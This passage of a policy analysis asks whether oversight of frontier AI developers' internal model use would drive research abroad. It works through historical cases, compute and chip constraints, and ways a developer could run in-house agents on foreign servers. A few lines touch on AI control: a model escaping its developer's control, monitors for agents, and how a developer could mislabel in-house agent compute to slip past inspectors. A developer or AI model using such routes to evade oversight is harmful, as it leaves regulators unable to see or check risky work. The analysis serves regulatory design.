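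The advisory committee's comparison of licensing delays is more useful for judging approval requirements. German officials often took two to three months to license a new product. American reviews were hardly slower, often taking 30 to 90 days. But German companies knew they would get the license, so they could promise delivery before it arrived. American companies could not count on approval even when a sale seemed to fit existing policy, and some lost the chance to bid.

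In January 2000 the government dropped most of the restrictions. American companies could export any encryption product to foreign businesses and individuals without a license, usually after a single review, though not to countries such as Iran and North Korea. Commerce Secretary William Daley said the change adjusted the rules to "marketplace realities", according to the USIS Washington File's *Clinton Administration Streamlines Encryption Rules* (2000). A month earlier, Network Associates had received a license to export PGP directly from the United States.

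Privacy advocates had also fought the controls for years, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that encryption source code was protected speech. But foreign competition made the policy harder to defend, because the controls did little to keep strong encryption from foreign customers once they could buy it from Amsterdam or Brisbane.

### Uber's self-driving cars

In December 2016 Uber began offering rides in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the state permit required for testing them. The permit cost $150, and about 20 companies, including Google and Tesla, already had one. Uber argued that the law covered only cars that could drive without a person watching, and its own still needed a driver ready to take over. A week later California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars. The next day Uber sent the cars by truck to Arizona, whose governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed them with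 "open arms and wide open roads".

The fee cannot have been the reason. A permit holder also had to report crashes and publish a yearly count of how often a human driver took over from the software. Internal figures leaked in March 2017 showed Uber's drivers taking over about once a mile, far more often than Google's, so Uber may well have wanted to avoid the comparison. It may also have objected on principle to asking permission.

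This weakens any argument that developers will comply with light oversight simply because it costs them less than 1% of their research spending. A company may object more to what outsiders will learn, or to the precedent, than to the expense. An AI developer willing to pay for an audit might still resist letting evaluators read its researchers' messages.

But Uber's departure was small and brief. It moved some test cars, while its engineers stayed in San Francisco and Pittsburgh. In March 2017, less than three months after leaving, it obtained the California permit and returned with two cars. It kept testing on a larger scale in Arizona. On March 18, 2018, one of its cars there struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Ducey suspended Uber's tests, and in May the company closed its Arizona program and laid off about 300 people.

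Federal investigators mainly blamed the test driver, who had been looking at a phone, but they also faulted Uber's safety practices and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. California's permit relied on companies to judge their own software, so it might not have prevented the crash. Still, the case shows that the place that attracts risky work can also bear the harm. But if a frontier model escaped its developer's control, much of the harm could fall on other countries, including the one that had tried to regulate it.

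### Token sales after the DAO report

In an initial coin offering, or token sale, a start-up raises money by selling digital tokens online. In July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission published a report on the DAO, an investment fund run largely by software. It concluded that the DAO's tokens were securities, so many other token sellers could expect to be covered by American securities law. The report made enforcement much more likely, though it created no new rule.

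In *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026) tested whether token sales then shifted to Europe. They counted monthly sales in eight world regions from 2014 to 2021 and compared Europe's change after the report with the average change elsewhere.

| Token sales per month | Before July 2017 | From July 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 2.6 | 18.7 | +16.1 |
| Average of the other seven regions | 0.5 | 2.7 | +2.2 |
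| Difference between the changes | | | 13.9 |

The main estimate is therefore that Europe gained about 14 extra sales a month. Its standard error of 6.6 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 27. When Sharma and colleagues exclude countries that were already centers for the industry, such as Switzerland, Britain and Malta, the estimate falls to 5.7.

The figure of 14 exaggerates the shift because Europe started with far more sales than the average region. Total token sales in the other regions grew 5.4-fold. If Europe had grown at that rate, it would have had 14.1 sales a month, and the same method would still have given a gain of 9.3. Europe actually grew 7.2-fold, which added about 4.6 sales a month beyond equal growth. A version of the analysis that compares growth rates also gives a smaller effect, with European sales about 32% higher than expected. Europe's share of the world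 total rose from 43% to 50%.

It is also unclear whether the extra sales came from the United States. In absolute numbers, North America gained slightly relative to the other regions, when it should have lost ground if sellers were fleeing American law. China and South Korea banned token sales in September 2017, two months after the DAO report, and some of Europe's new sellers may have come from those countries. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that other events could explain the timing and do not claim to prove that the report caused the shift.

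Even a real shift in where projects were registered might have moved little of the actual work. The data place each project where its legal entity was registered, if that was known, but a Swiss foundation could raise money for programmers in California. Tezos did something close to this in July 2017, shortly before the DAO report. Investors sued in California, and the project settled for $25 million in 2020. A foreign address did not exempt a seller from American law if it kept selling to Americans.

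### Do polluting factories move?

Economists have studied the offshoring of pollution since the 1970s. The pollution haven hypothesis predicts that strict environmental rules will raise costs and gradually shift polluting production to places with looser rules. Research on this hypothesis is the closest large body of evidence on whether regulation would drive AI research abroad, and it does not rely on a few famous cases.

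*The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, covers trade, investment, jobs, productivity and innovation. It finds that environmental regulation has small effects, mostly in a few energy-intensive industries. Transport costs, skilled workers, raw materials and closeness to customers mattered much more than regulation to where companies produced. In one study of 42 countries, a 10% wider gap in energy prices between two trading partners raised imports by 0.2%.

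One reason is that the rules were cheap to follow. In 2005 American manufacturers spent an average of 0.4% of their revenue on controlling pollution, and steelmakers, paper mills and oil refineries spent about 1%. Scott Alexander's $25 million estimate for testing is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annual sales. By this measure, light oversight gives a large developer even less reason to leave than pollution control gave most factories. The comparison doesn't apply to a waiting period, which takes up research time.

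Another reason is that polluting industries tend to own expensive plants that are hard to move. Dechezleprêtre and Sato warn that averages across all industries understate the effect on those that can move easily. Distance also matters. A study of the whole United States found that differences between states had no systematic effect on where companies built new plants. Within New York State, however, where a company can move to another county and keep its workers and customers, counties under strict air pollution rules attracted 63% fewer relocating plants than other counties.

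Companies also responded to regulation without closing plants. Between 1982 and 1988, American plants in strictly regulated counties were less likely to close than plants elsewhere, but they grew more slowly if they stayed open. American multinationals whose home counties came under stricter air pollution rules increased their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%.

Two more recent studies of multinational companies seem to disagree. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2022) followed 1,122 companies, 261 of them subject to the EU's carbon market, and found no sign that the market had pushed emissions to other parts of the world. But *Exporting pollution* (Ben-David, Jang and colleagues, 2021) found that companies based in countries with strict environmental policies did their polluting in countries with weaker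 ones.

The results may differ because the carbon market put a modest price on emissions, whereas Ben-David and colleagues compared countries' environmental policies as a whole, which may vary much more. They also found that companies from strict countries emitted less CO2 worldwide, so moving some pollution abroad did not cancel the benefit of the rules. Oversight of internal AI use could likewise reduce risk even if some of the work moved abroad, unless that was the riskiest work.

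### Can regulation pay for itself?

Michael Porter, an economist at Harvard Business School, argued in the 1990s that well-designed environmental rules could make companies more competitive. A rule might lead a company to find savings it had overlooked, or to develop a clean technology that other countries would later need to buy. The weak version of Porter's hypothesis is only that regulation encourages innovation, while the strong version is that the innovation more than covers the cost of complying.

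The weak version, that regulation leads companies to innovate, is well supported. The EU's carbon market, for example, raised regulated companies' innovation in low-carbon technology by about 30% compared with similar companies. There is much less support for the strong version, that this innovation makes companies more competitive. Dechezleprêtre and Sato found no evidence of it, although innovation did reduce the net cost of regulation. They also knew of no study that had tested whether a country's companies gain a lasting advantage when it regulates before other countries do.

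Estimates of how environmental regulation affects productivity vary widely. Oil refineries around Los Angeles lost productivity when air rules tightened, then overtook refineries elsewhere after a few years. In a much larger American study, productivity fell by 4.8% at polluting plants in strictly regulated counties. *Environmental policies and firm productivity* (Deixelberger, 2026) covers EU companies from 2013 to 2022 and finds average effects that are small and often indistinguishable from zero. The OECD considers the evidence inconclusive.

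Abiri relies on this literature to argue that regulation often helps innovation, and credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and BYD, the American and Chinese electric carmakers. The research supports a weaker claim. A study of about 3,000 car-industry companies found that higher fuel prices led to more innovation in electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars, but that innovation in conventional cars fell by almost as much.

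A government might want to redirect research. If oversight led AI developers to invent better ways of monitoring agents, it would be achieving its purpose. But an engineer who builds a monitor is not improving the next model, so unless the monitor also saves research time, this benefit does not answer the objection that oversight creates a competitive disadvantage.

### Evidence that regulation costs more

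Studies of the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), give opponents of regulation better support. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared investment in young European and American technology companies before and after the law took effect in May 2018. In the first few months afterward, European companies had 17.6% fewer weekly deals than the comparison predicted, and the average deal raised 39.6% less.

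Those numbers are large, but they cover a very short period, when investors were most uncertain about how regulators would apply the law. They are also relative, so if an investor moves money from a European company to an American one, the gap widens by twice the amount that Europe lost.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a large cloud computing provider. After the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, European companies stored 26% less data than comparable American companies and processed 15% less. The effect was equivalent to a 20% increase in the cost of data. Some of that reduction was intended, since the GDPR discourages companies from keeping personal information they do not need.

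The GDPR covers companies anywhere in the world that offer services to people in the EU. A German start-up that moved to Texas would still be covered if it kept serving Germans. The studies therefore measure costs that companies bore without leaving, and provide little evidence about whether those companies would have moved if moving had freed them from the law.

French labor law provides a cleaner test because many duties begin when a company reaches 50 employees. It must then set up a works council, share profits with its staff and follow stricter procedures for large layoffs. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) found that the share of companies producing patents drops sharply just below the threshold. A company with 48 employees has less reason to develop a product that would make it grow, because reaching 50 would bring the extra duties.

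In a model of the whole economy based on this pattern, the rules act like a tax of about 2.5% on profits and reduce total innovation by 5% to 6%. Most of the loss comes from companies innovating less, and the rest from having too many small companies. So a modest burden can reduce innovation by more than its direct cost suggests.

But the loss was in incremental innovation. Companies near the threshold were about as likely as before to produce radical inventions, presumably because a breakthrough is worth far more than the duties cost. A frontier developer that expects its next model to be worth billions is in a similar position. The study also concerns employment rules, which cost more as a company hires, whereas most duties in American state AI laws cost about the same regardless of the developer's size.

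California's $500 million revenue threshold could still lead a developer with, say, $490 million in sales to delay a product or split itself in two, although the law counts affiliates' revenue to prevent such splits. The leading developers passed the threshold long ago, so it gives them no reason to stay small.

### Is regulation why Europe lags?

Opponents often point to Europe, which has strict digital rules and few large technology companies. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, disputes the connection in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). Bradford gives more weight to other differences:

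- European start-ups have less venture capital available and weaker stock markets in which to sell shares.
- Bankruptcy laws in many European countries punish failed founders for longer, which discourages risky ventures.
- The United States has been better at attracting talented immigrants, many of whom have founded technology companies.
- Languages and national laws still divide the European market.

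The timing supports Bradford. Amazon, Google and Facebook all started more than a decade before the GDPR took effect. Europe's 1995 privacy law was weaker, and regulators rarely imposed large fines under it. If strict digital rules had been the main cause, the gap should have opened later.

However, Bradford explains a gap that developed over decades, while the GDPR studies measure the effects of one law, so regulation could be a minor cause of Europe's lag and still have reduced venture investment in 2018. Requiring audits of internal AI use also wouldn't give the United States Europe's other disadvantages. The country would keep its investors, bankruptcy law and large domestic market, though a restrictive immigration policy could weaken its advantage in talent.

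### When do companies move?

| Case | Cost of moving | Willing host | The rule | Did leaving avoid it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Low | Several countries | Strict and uncertain | Yes, if foreigners did the work | New teams abroad |
| Uber | Very low | Arizona | Light, but Uber disputed it | Yes | Test cars left for under three months |
| Token sales | Very low | Several European countries | Uncertain | Only without American buyers | Europe's share rose modestly |
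| Polluting factories | Usually high | Many | Mostly cheap | Yes | Small average shifts |
| EU privacy law | Moderate | The United States | Strict and at first uncertain | No, if serving Europeans | Less investment and data use |

The cost of moving seems to be the best predictor of whether a company will move to escape regulation. A factory could nearly always escape local pollution rules by moving, but few did, because rebuilding cost more than complying. The companies that left quickly had little to move. Uber used a few trucks to move its self-driving cars, and a company selling crypto tokens could set up in Zug, Switzerland, by hiring a lawyer there.

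Moving is faster and safer for companies when the government at the destination welcomes them. Arizona's governor had already invited self-driving companies, and Swiss regulators published guidance for token sellers. How officials behave can matter more than the written law. One study in the review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato found that weak enforcement attracted American multinationals' production, but lax written rules did not.

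Strict rules give companies more reason to leave, and uncertain rules can give them nearly as much. A company can plan around a three-month review if it knows it will be approved. Uber is the exception here, since it left over a light and fairly clear requirement. One case does not show that such reactions are typical, but there are so few frontier developers that a single unusually stubborn one could matter.

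Leaving a country is worthwhile only if the rule stops applying to the company that leaves. This happened with encryption rules, but companies that kept serving Europeans still had to comply with Europe's rules. When legislators draft a rule, they can influence whether it will still apply to companies that leave, and they can make it more predictable by setting deadlines and clear criteria. They have much less control over how much it costs to move or whether another government will welcome a developer.

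## How easily could a frontier developer move, and which rules would follow it?

Moving a whole frontier developer out of the United States would probably take years and put its supply of chips at risk. Moving some of its in-house AI agents to servers abroad could take only weeks, and few outsiders would notice. But US law could more easily still apply after the second kind of move, because the company and its staff would remain in the country. The objection that regulation would drive research abroad is therefore strongest against rules that depend on where the computers are, and legislators can avoid writing such rules.

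### Compute and chips

Compute is the hardest input to move. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that countries other than the United States and China have received only about 18% of AI compute since 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents (a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip), so those countries have roughly 3.1 million. OpenAI alone has about 1.7 million, according to an Epoch AI estimate based on the company's disclosed power capacity. Replacing all of OpenAI's compute outside the United States and China would take more than half of the AI compute there, though this fraction is approximate because the figures come from different dates.

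Building new data centers is slow. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates how long a large project takes from approval to running its first chips. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is the fastest of the ten countries studied, at 22 months, followed by the United States at 24. Britain takes 34 and Germany 42. The record for power capacity in a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continued, a site approved today and designed to match the current record would open with less than a quarter of the new record capacity if it were built in the UAE, and less than a tenth if it were built in Britain.

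American export rules are another obstacle. Since 2023, the UAE and Saudi Arabia have been in the country groups that need US licenses for advanced chips, as the researcher Lennart Heim explained in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. A Commerce Department rule published on November 19, 2026 restores the license requirements for those groups and adds Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. For the five added countries, it exempts qualifying buyers and users whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

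That exclusion favors partial moves over complete ones. An American developer can generally put chips in Singapore without a license. If it moved its headquarters there, it would need the US government's permission to get more chips. It would also struggle to find another supplier, since American companies design most leading AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them.

### People, money and security

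Researchers can move more easily than data centers, and several countries try to attract them. Britain has a Global Talent visa, the UAE offers ten-year residence, and Singapore has a five-year pass for very highly paid workers. But many researchers have families and colleagues they don't want to leave, and foreign researchers waiting for permanent residence in the United States would usually have to finish the process from abroad if they left. A developer that moved could lose some of its best people to competitors that stayed.

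Raising capital would be less of a problem, since American investors buy foreign shares and many foreign companies list in New York. But reincorporating abroad might not save much tax. If a company's existing shareholders own at least 80% of its new foreign parent, the United States generally continues to tax it as an American company.

Government contracts are small compared with a leading developer's sales. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is about 0.6% of Anthropic's annualized sales for the first half of 2026. Losing access to classified work could matter more. A company under foreign ownership or control can't normally hold the necessary security clearance without accepting special safeguards.

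The risk of theft is a better reason to stay. A developer that puts its best model on foreign servers has to trust the people who run them, and the host government may be able to demand access. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn of Gulf states' close ties to the Chinese government. Japan and Britain would worry American officials less.

| Host | What it offers | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Energy, state capital and, in the UAE, fast construction | Chip licenses, war, ties to China |
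| Japan | An American alliance, permissive copyright law, an AI law without penalties | Very little AI compute so far |
| Britain | Google DeepMind and other research groups, faster planning in designated zones | Slow grid connections |
| Singapore | Business-friendly regulators, established cloud data centers | Little land and power, chip licenses for companies based outside the United States |

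War could erase the Gulf's advantage as a site for AI data centers. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that, before accounting for war, an AI data center is worth 3.5% more over its life in the UAE than in the United States. If a short war delayed construction by six months and raised insurance and building costs, they estimate it would be worth 1.7% less in the UAE. After a longer war, it would be worth 7.8% less.

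### Four kinds of move

A developer could move the whole company, including its headquarters, legal parent and leadership. All the obstacles above would apply, and the move would be public. Moving a research team is much easier, especially for a developer that already has a laboratory in London or Zurich. A team of fifty could probably relocate within a few months, and it could keep using American data centers.

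The third option is to move only a training run, as Alibaba and ByteDance did. The run needs a very large cluster for weeks or months, and few such clusters exist outside the United States and China. Moving it also wouldn't avoid most rules on internal use. If a waiting period bars a developer from using its newest model for research, its researchers in California still can't use that model to design the next one, even if the next one is trained in Norway.

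The fourth option is to run in-house agents abroad while everyone stays put. It requires no visas, new offices or construction:

1. The developer copies a model's weights to servers that it owns or rents in another country.
2. Researchers in San Francisco give the agents tasks over the internet. A delay of a fraction of a second doesn't matter when a task takes hours.
3. The agents write code and run experiments on the foreign machines.
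4. The results come back, and the researchers use them to build the next model.

If OpenAI's agents used a fifth of its compute, an arbitrary fraction, they would use 340,000 H100-equivalents, or about 11% of the compute outside the United States and China. Finding that much abroad would take time, but the company could start with far less. Developers also run models abroad for local customers, and could switch some of those servers to in-house work when demand is low without signing a new contract.

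Whether this is worthwhile depends on the rule. A 75-day wait might set a developer back 15 days per model, on the lowest of the earlier estimates. At Anthropic's spending rate in the third quarter of 2026, 15 days of compute costs about $1.6 billion. If the wait applied only to computers at home, a developer could pay a large premium for foreign servers and still benefit. Using foreign servers to avoid a quarterly risk summary would save it very little and expose it to a higher risk of theft.

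### Which rules would still apply?

The table assumes that legislators have written each rule to reach as far as its legal basis allows.

| What the rule depends on | Whole company moves | Research team moves | Training run moves | Only agents run abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the computers are | No | If they stay | No | No |
| Where the staff work | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Where the company is incorporated | No, if it reincorporates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
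| Doing business in the country | Yes, while it sells there | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who controls the company | If control stays | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions on American chips | Yes, if it uses them abroad | If it uses them abroad | Yes | Yes |
| Duties on American cloud providers | If it rents from them | If it rents from them | If it rents from them | If it rents from them |

A rule that covers any use of a model by or for the developer, wherever the computers are, would therefore apply to agents on foreign servers. The managers who can answer questions and the money to pay fines would still be in the country. The EU's AI Act already works partly this way. Yew and colleagues explain that it covers systems whose deployer is based in the EU. A Paris laboratory that ran its agents in Singapore would not be exempt just because the servers were there, though it might still claim one of the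 Act's research exemptions.

Some American laws already apply to companies abroad. The embargo on Cuba covers foreign companies that Americans own or control, and the law against bribing foreign officials covers companies with shares listed in the United States, including many foreign ones. But American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the country, so Congress would have to state clearly that a law on internal use applies abroad too.

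Other governments may object to rules that follow a developer abroad. Shemtov argues in *Against Extraterritorial Reach* that Britain should not extend its copyright rules to models trained overseas. The objection is weaker when a government regulates its own companies' work abroad than when it regulates a foreign company's. Even so, officials can't inspect a building in Abu Dhabi without the host government's consent, and NIH's experience with the Wuhan laboratory shows how little formal authority can achieve without access.

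### Why product rules don't solve the problem

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) warns of "regulatory flight" and suggests attaching rules to the models that people in a jurisdiction can use. People are unlikely to move to another country for a different chatbot, and companies want their business, so a developer that moved abroad would still have to follow the rules to keep those customers.

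This fails for a model used only inside the company. Suppose a developer sells an older model in the United States and uses a stronger one in-house in Japan. It can comply with every rule on the older model, and American customers can't pressure it by refusing to buy the stronger one, because it isn't for sale. Anderljung and colleagues recognized part of this problem and suggested that licenses for development might also be needed.

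Copyright scholars face a similar problem. *Location Is All You Need* considers regulating what AI models produce if governments can't prevent companies from training them abroad. But an in-house agent's output is mostly code and experimental results, which the public never sees.

Legislators can still regulate a company through its sales in their country. They could require any developer that sells a model there to report on all its frontier models, including those it uses only in-house and abroad. The developer could then escape the duty only by giving up the whole market, which would cost the leading American companies far more than an audit. The requirement would not affect a start-up with no sales, at least until it wanted to sell something.

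### Moves between American states

A frontier developer could move from California to Texas much more easily than it could leave the country. Its researchers would need no new visas, the same chip rules would apply, and it would keep its American customers and investors. The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2, is already in Tennessee.

Companies compare states when choosing data center sites. Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute America's fast construction to developers building in friendly states, often far from large cities. That flexibility may shrink, since legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new data centers. But these disputes are about land, power and pollution rather than in-house use of AI.

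Some companies have also made commitments that would be awkward to break. When California's attorney general approved OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, he said the company had committed to stay in the state.

A state has less freedom than Congress to make its law follow a developer. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on raising pigs whose meat is sold there, even though most of the farms were in other states. The ruling helps states defend conditions on sales. A California rule on a Texas company's in-house work would be easier to challenge if it had no connection to anything the company sold or did in California. A company with customers or researchers in the state has such a connection.

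Only a federal law would remove a developer's incentive to move between states. Such moves don't help China, so they are mainly a reason to make the rules national.

### What cloud providers could do

Most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A duty on American cloud providers could therefore also cover many foreign data centers. The CLOUD Act of 2018 set a precedent by letting American authorities demand data that providers under US jurisdiction hold abroad.

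*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for these providers. They would protect models from theft, record how much compute each customer uses, verify customers' identities and some facts about their work, and in some cases cut off customers who break the rules. Providers already collect much of the information these roles require in order to bill customers.

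The proposal has a serious gap in how it covers in-house agents. A provider can probably tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much compute it uses. But the provider can't see what the model is doing without access to the customer's code and data, so an agent improving its successor could look much like a chatbot answering questions.

Inspectors could still use the records to find hidden work. Suppose cloud providers report that a developer used 1 million H100-equivalents worldwide, while the developer accounts for 900,000 in its reports on training, customers and in-house use. An inspector could ask about the other 100,000. This works only if the inspector can check the developer's breakdown, for example by comparing it with customer bills. Otherwise the developer could count its in-house agents' work as service to customers. Embedded evaluators with access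 to internal logs would make this mislabeling much harder.

Google and Meta own large data centers, so they would be reporting on themselves. Heim and colleagues want the duties to cover such in-house compute so that a company can't avoid them by claiming it has no outside customer. Foreign providers may be outside American law, and foreign customers might switch to them if they thought American clouds were passing information to the US government.

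Washington could use chip export controls to reach some of those providers. The November rule requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies based in China. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said the rule was meant to stop such companies from avoiding the chip restrictions by renting computers in third countries. Washington could similarly require foreign data centers that want chips to report large in-house workloads by American developers. It has not done so and might need new authority from Congress.

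Export rules could also cover the models. The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, would have restricted exports of closed frontier models' weights worldwide, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*. It also required the large American cloud companies to keep at least half of their compute in the United States. The Trump administration withdrew the framework. A similar rule on weights could apply to agents that a developer ran abroad, since the model's weights would have to be on the foreign servers. But the framework exempted close allies, so a developer could still have used servers in Japan or Britain.

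### Could allies agree on common rules?

If the likely hosts had the same rules, a developer would gain nothing by moving between them. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) analyzes the prospects for common rules, treating regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies comply or evade. The government can then tolerate the evasion or extend its enforcement, perhaps beyond its borders. As a last resort, a company can leave the market.

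When many countries regulate AI, governments face a trade-off. Companies can exploit the differences between rules that apply only at home, but if governments extend their rules abroad, companies face overlapping demands and may have to build separate products for different countries. Lancieri and colleagues expect this trade-off to push countries with similar interests toward common rules, but doubt that the whole world will agree. They predict that governments will insist on independence where the stakes are highest, such as in compute infrastructure, and cooperate selectively elsewhere.

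Internal use changes that trade-off because a developer doesn't need a separate product for each country and could send much the same risk summary to several governments. Overlapping rules would therefore burden it less, so it would have less reason to lobby for common ones. Waiting periods are an exception, because different start dates or definitions could complicate a shared research project.

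Governments also have less leverage over one another here than in merger review. Lancieri and colleagues point out that countries aligned their merger reviews because a single jurisdiction could block a large international deal. No ally has a comparable veto over what a company does with its own model in another country.

Competition for investment could lower standards. Lancieri and colleagues describe President Trump's 2025 order rescinding AI safety measures as a possible invitation for companies to shift operations to the United States. They also say that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and kept it from enforcing the EU's common privacy law. EU countries also have programs that let companies test AI under supervision, and *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that companies may choose whichever country has a reputation for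 leniency. Allies would therefore have to agree on enforcement as well as on the text of the rules.

For light oversight, though, governments can offer developers things worth more than lax rules. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a single 100-megawatt data center three months late costs about $178 million over its life, seven times Scott Alexander's $25 million estimate for a year of testing. A country could ask for audits in return for faster permits and still appeal to developers. Governments would be much more tempted to undercut each other on a waiting period, because 15 days of lost progress could cost a developer more than a billion dollars.

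Phillips-Robins and colleagues want a loose coalition of democracies with common standards for transparency and incident reporting. It could start small, since few countries can host frontier work at scale. That also makes it vulnerable, because a single well-supplied defector could give developers somewhere to move. If the United States led the coalition, it could threaten to withhold chips from such a host. Britain or the EU would have much less leverage if the lax host were the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute and controls the supply of chips.
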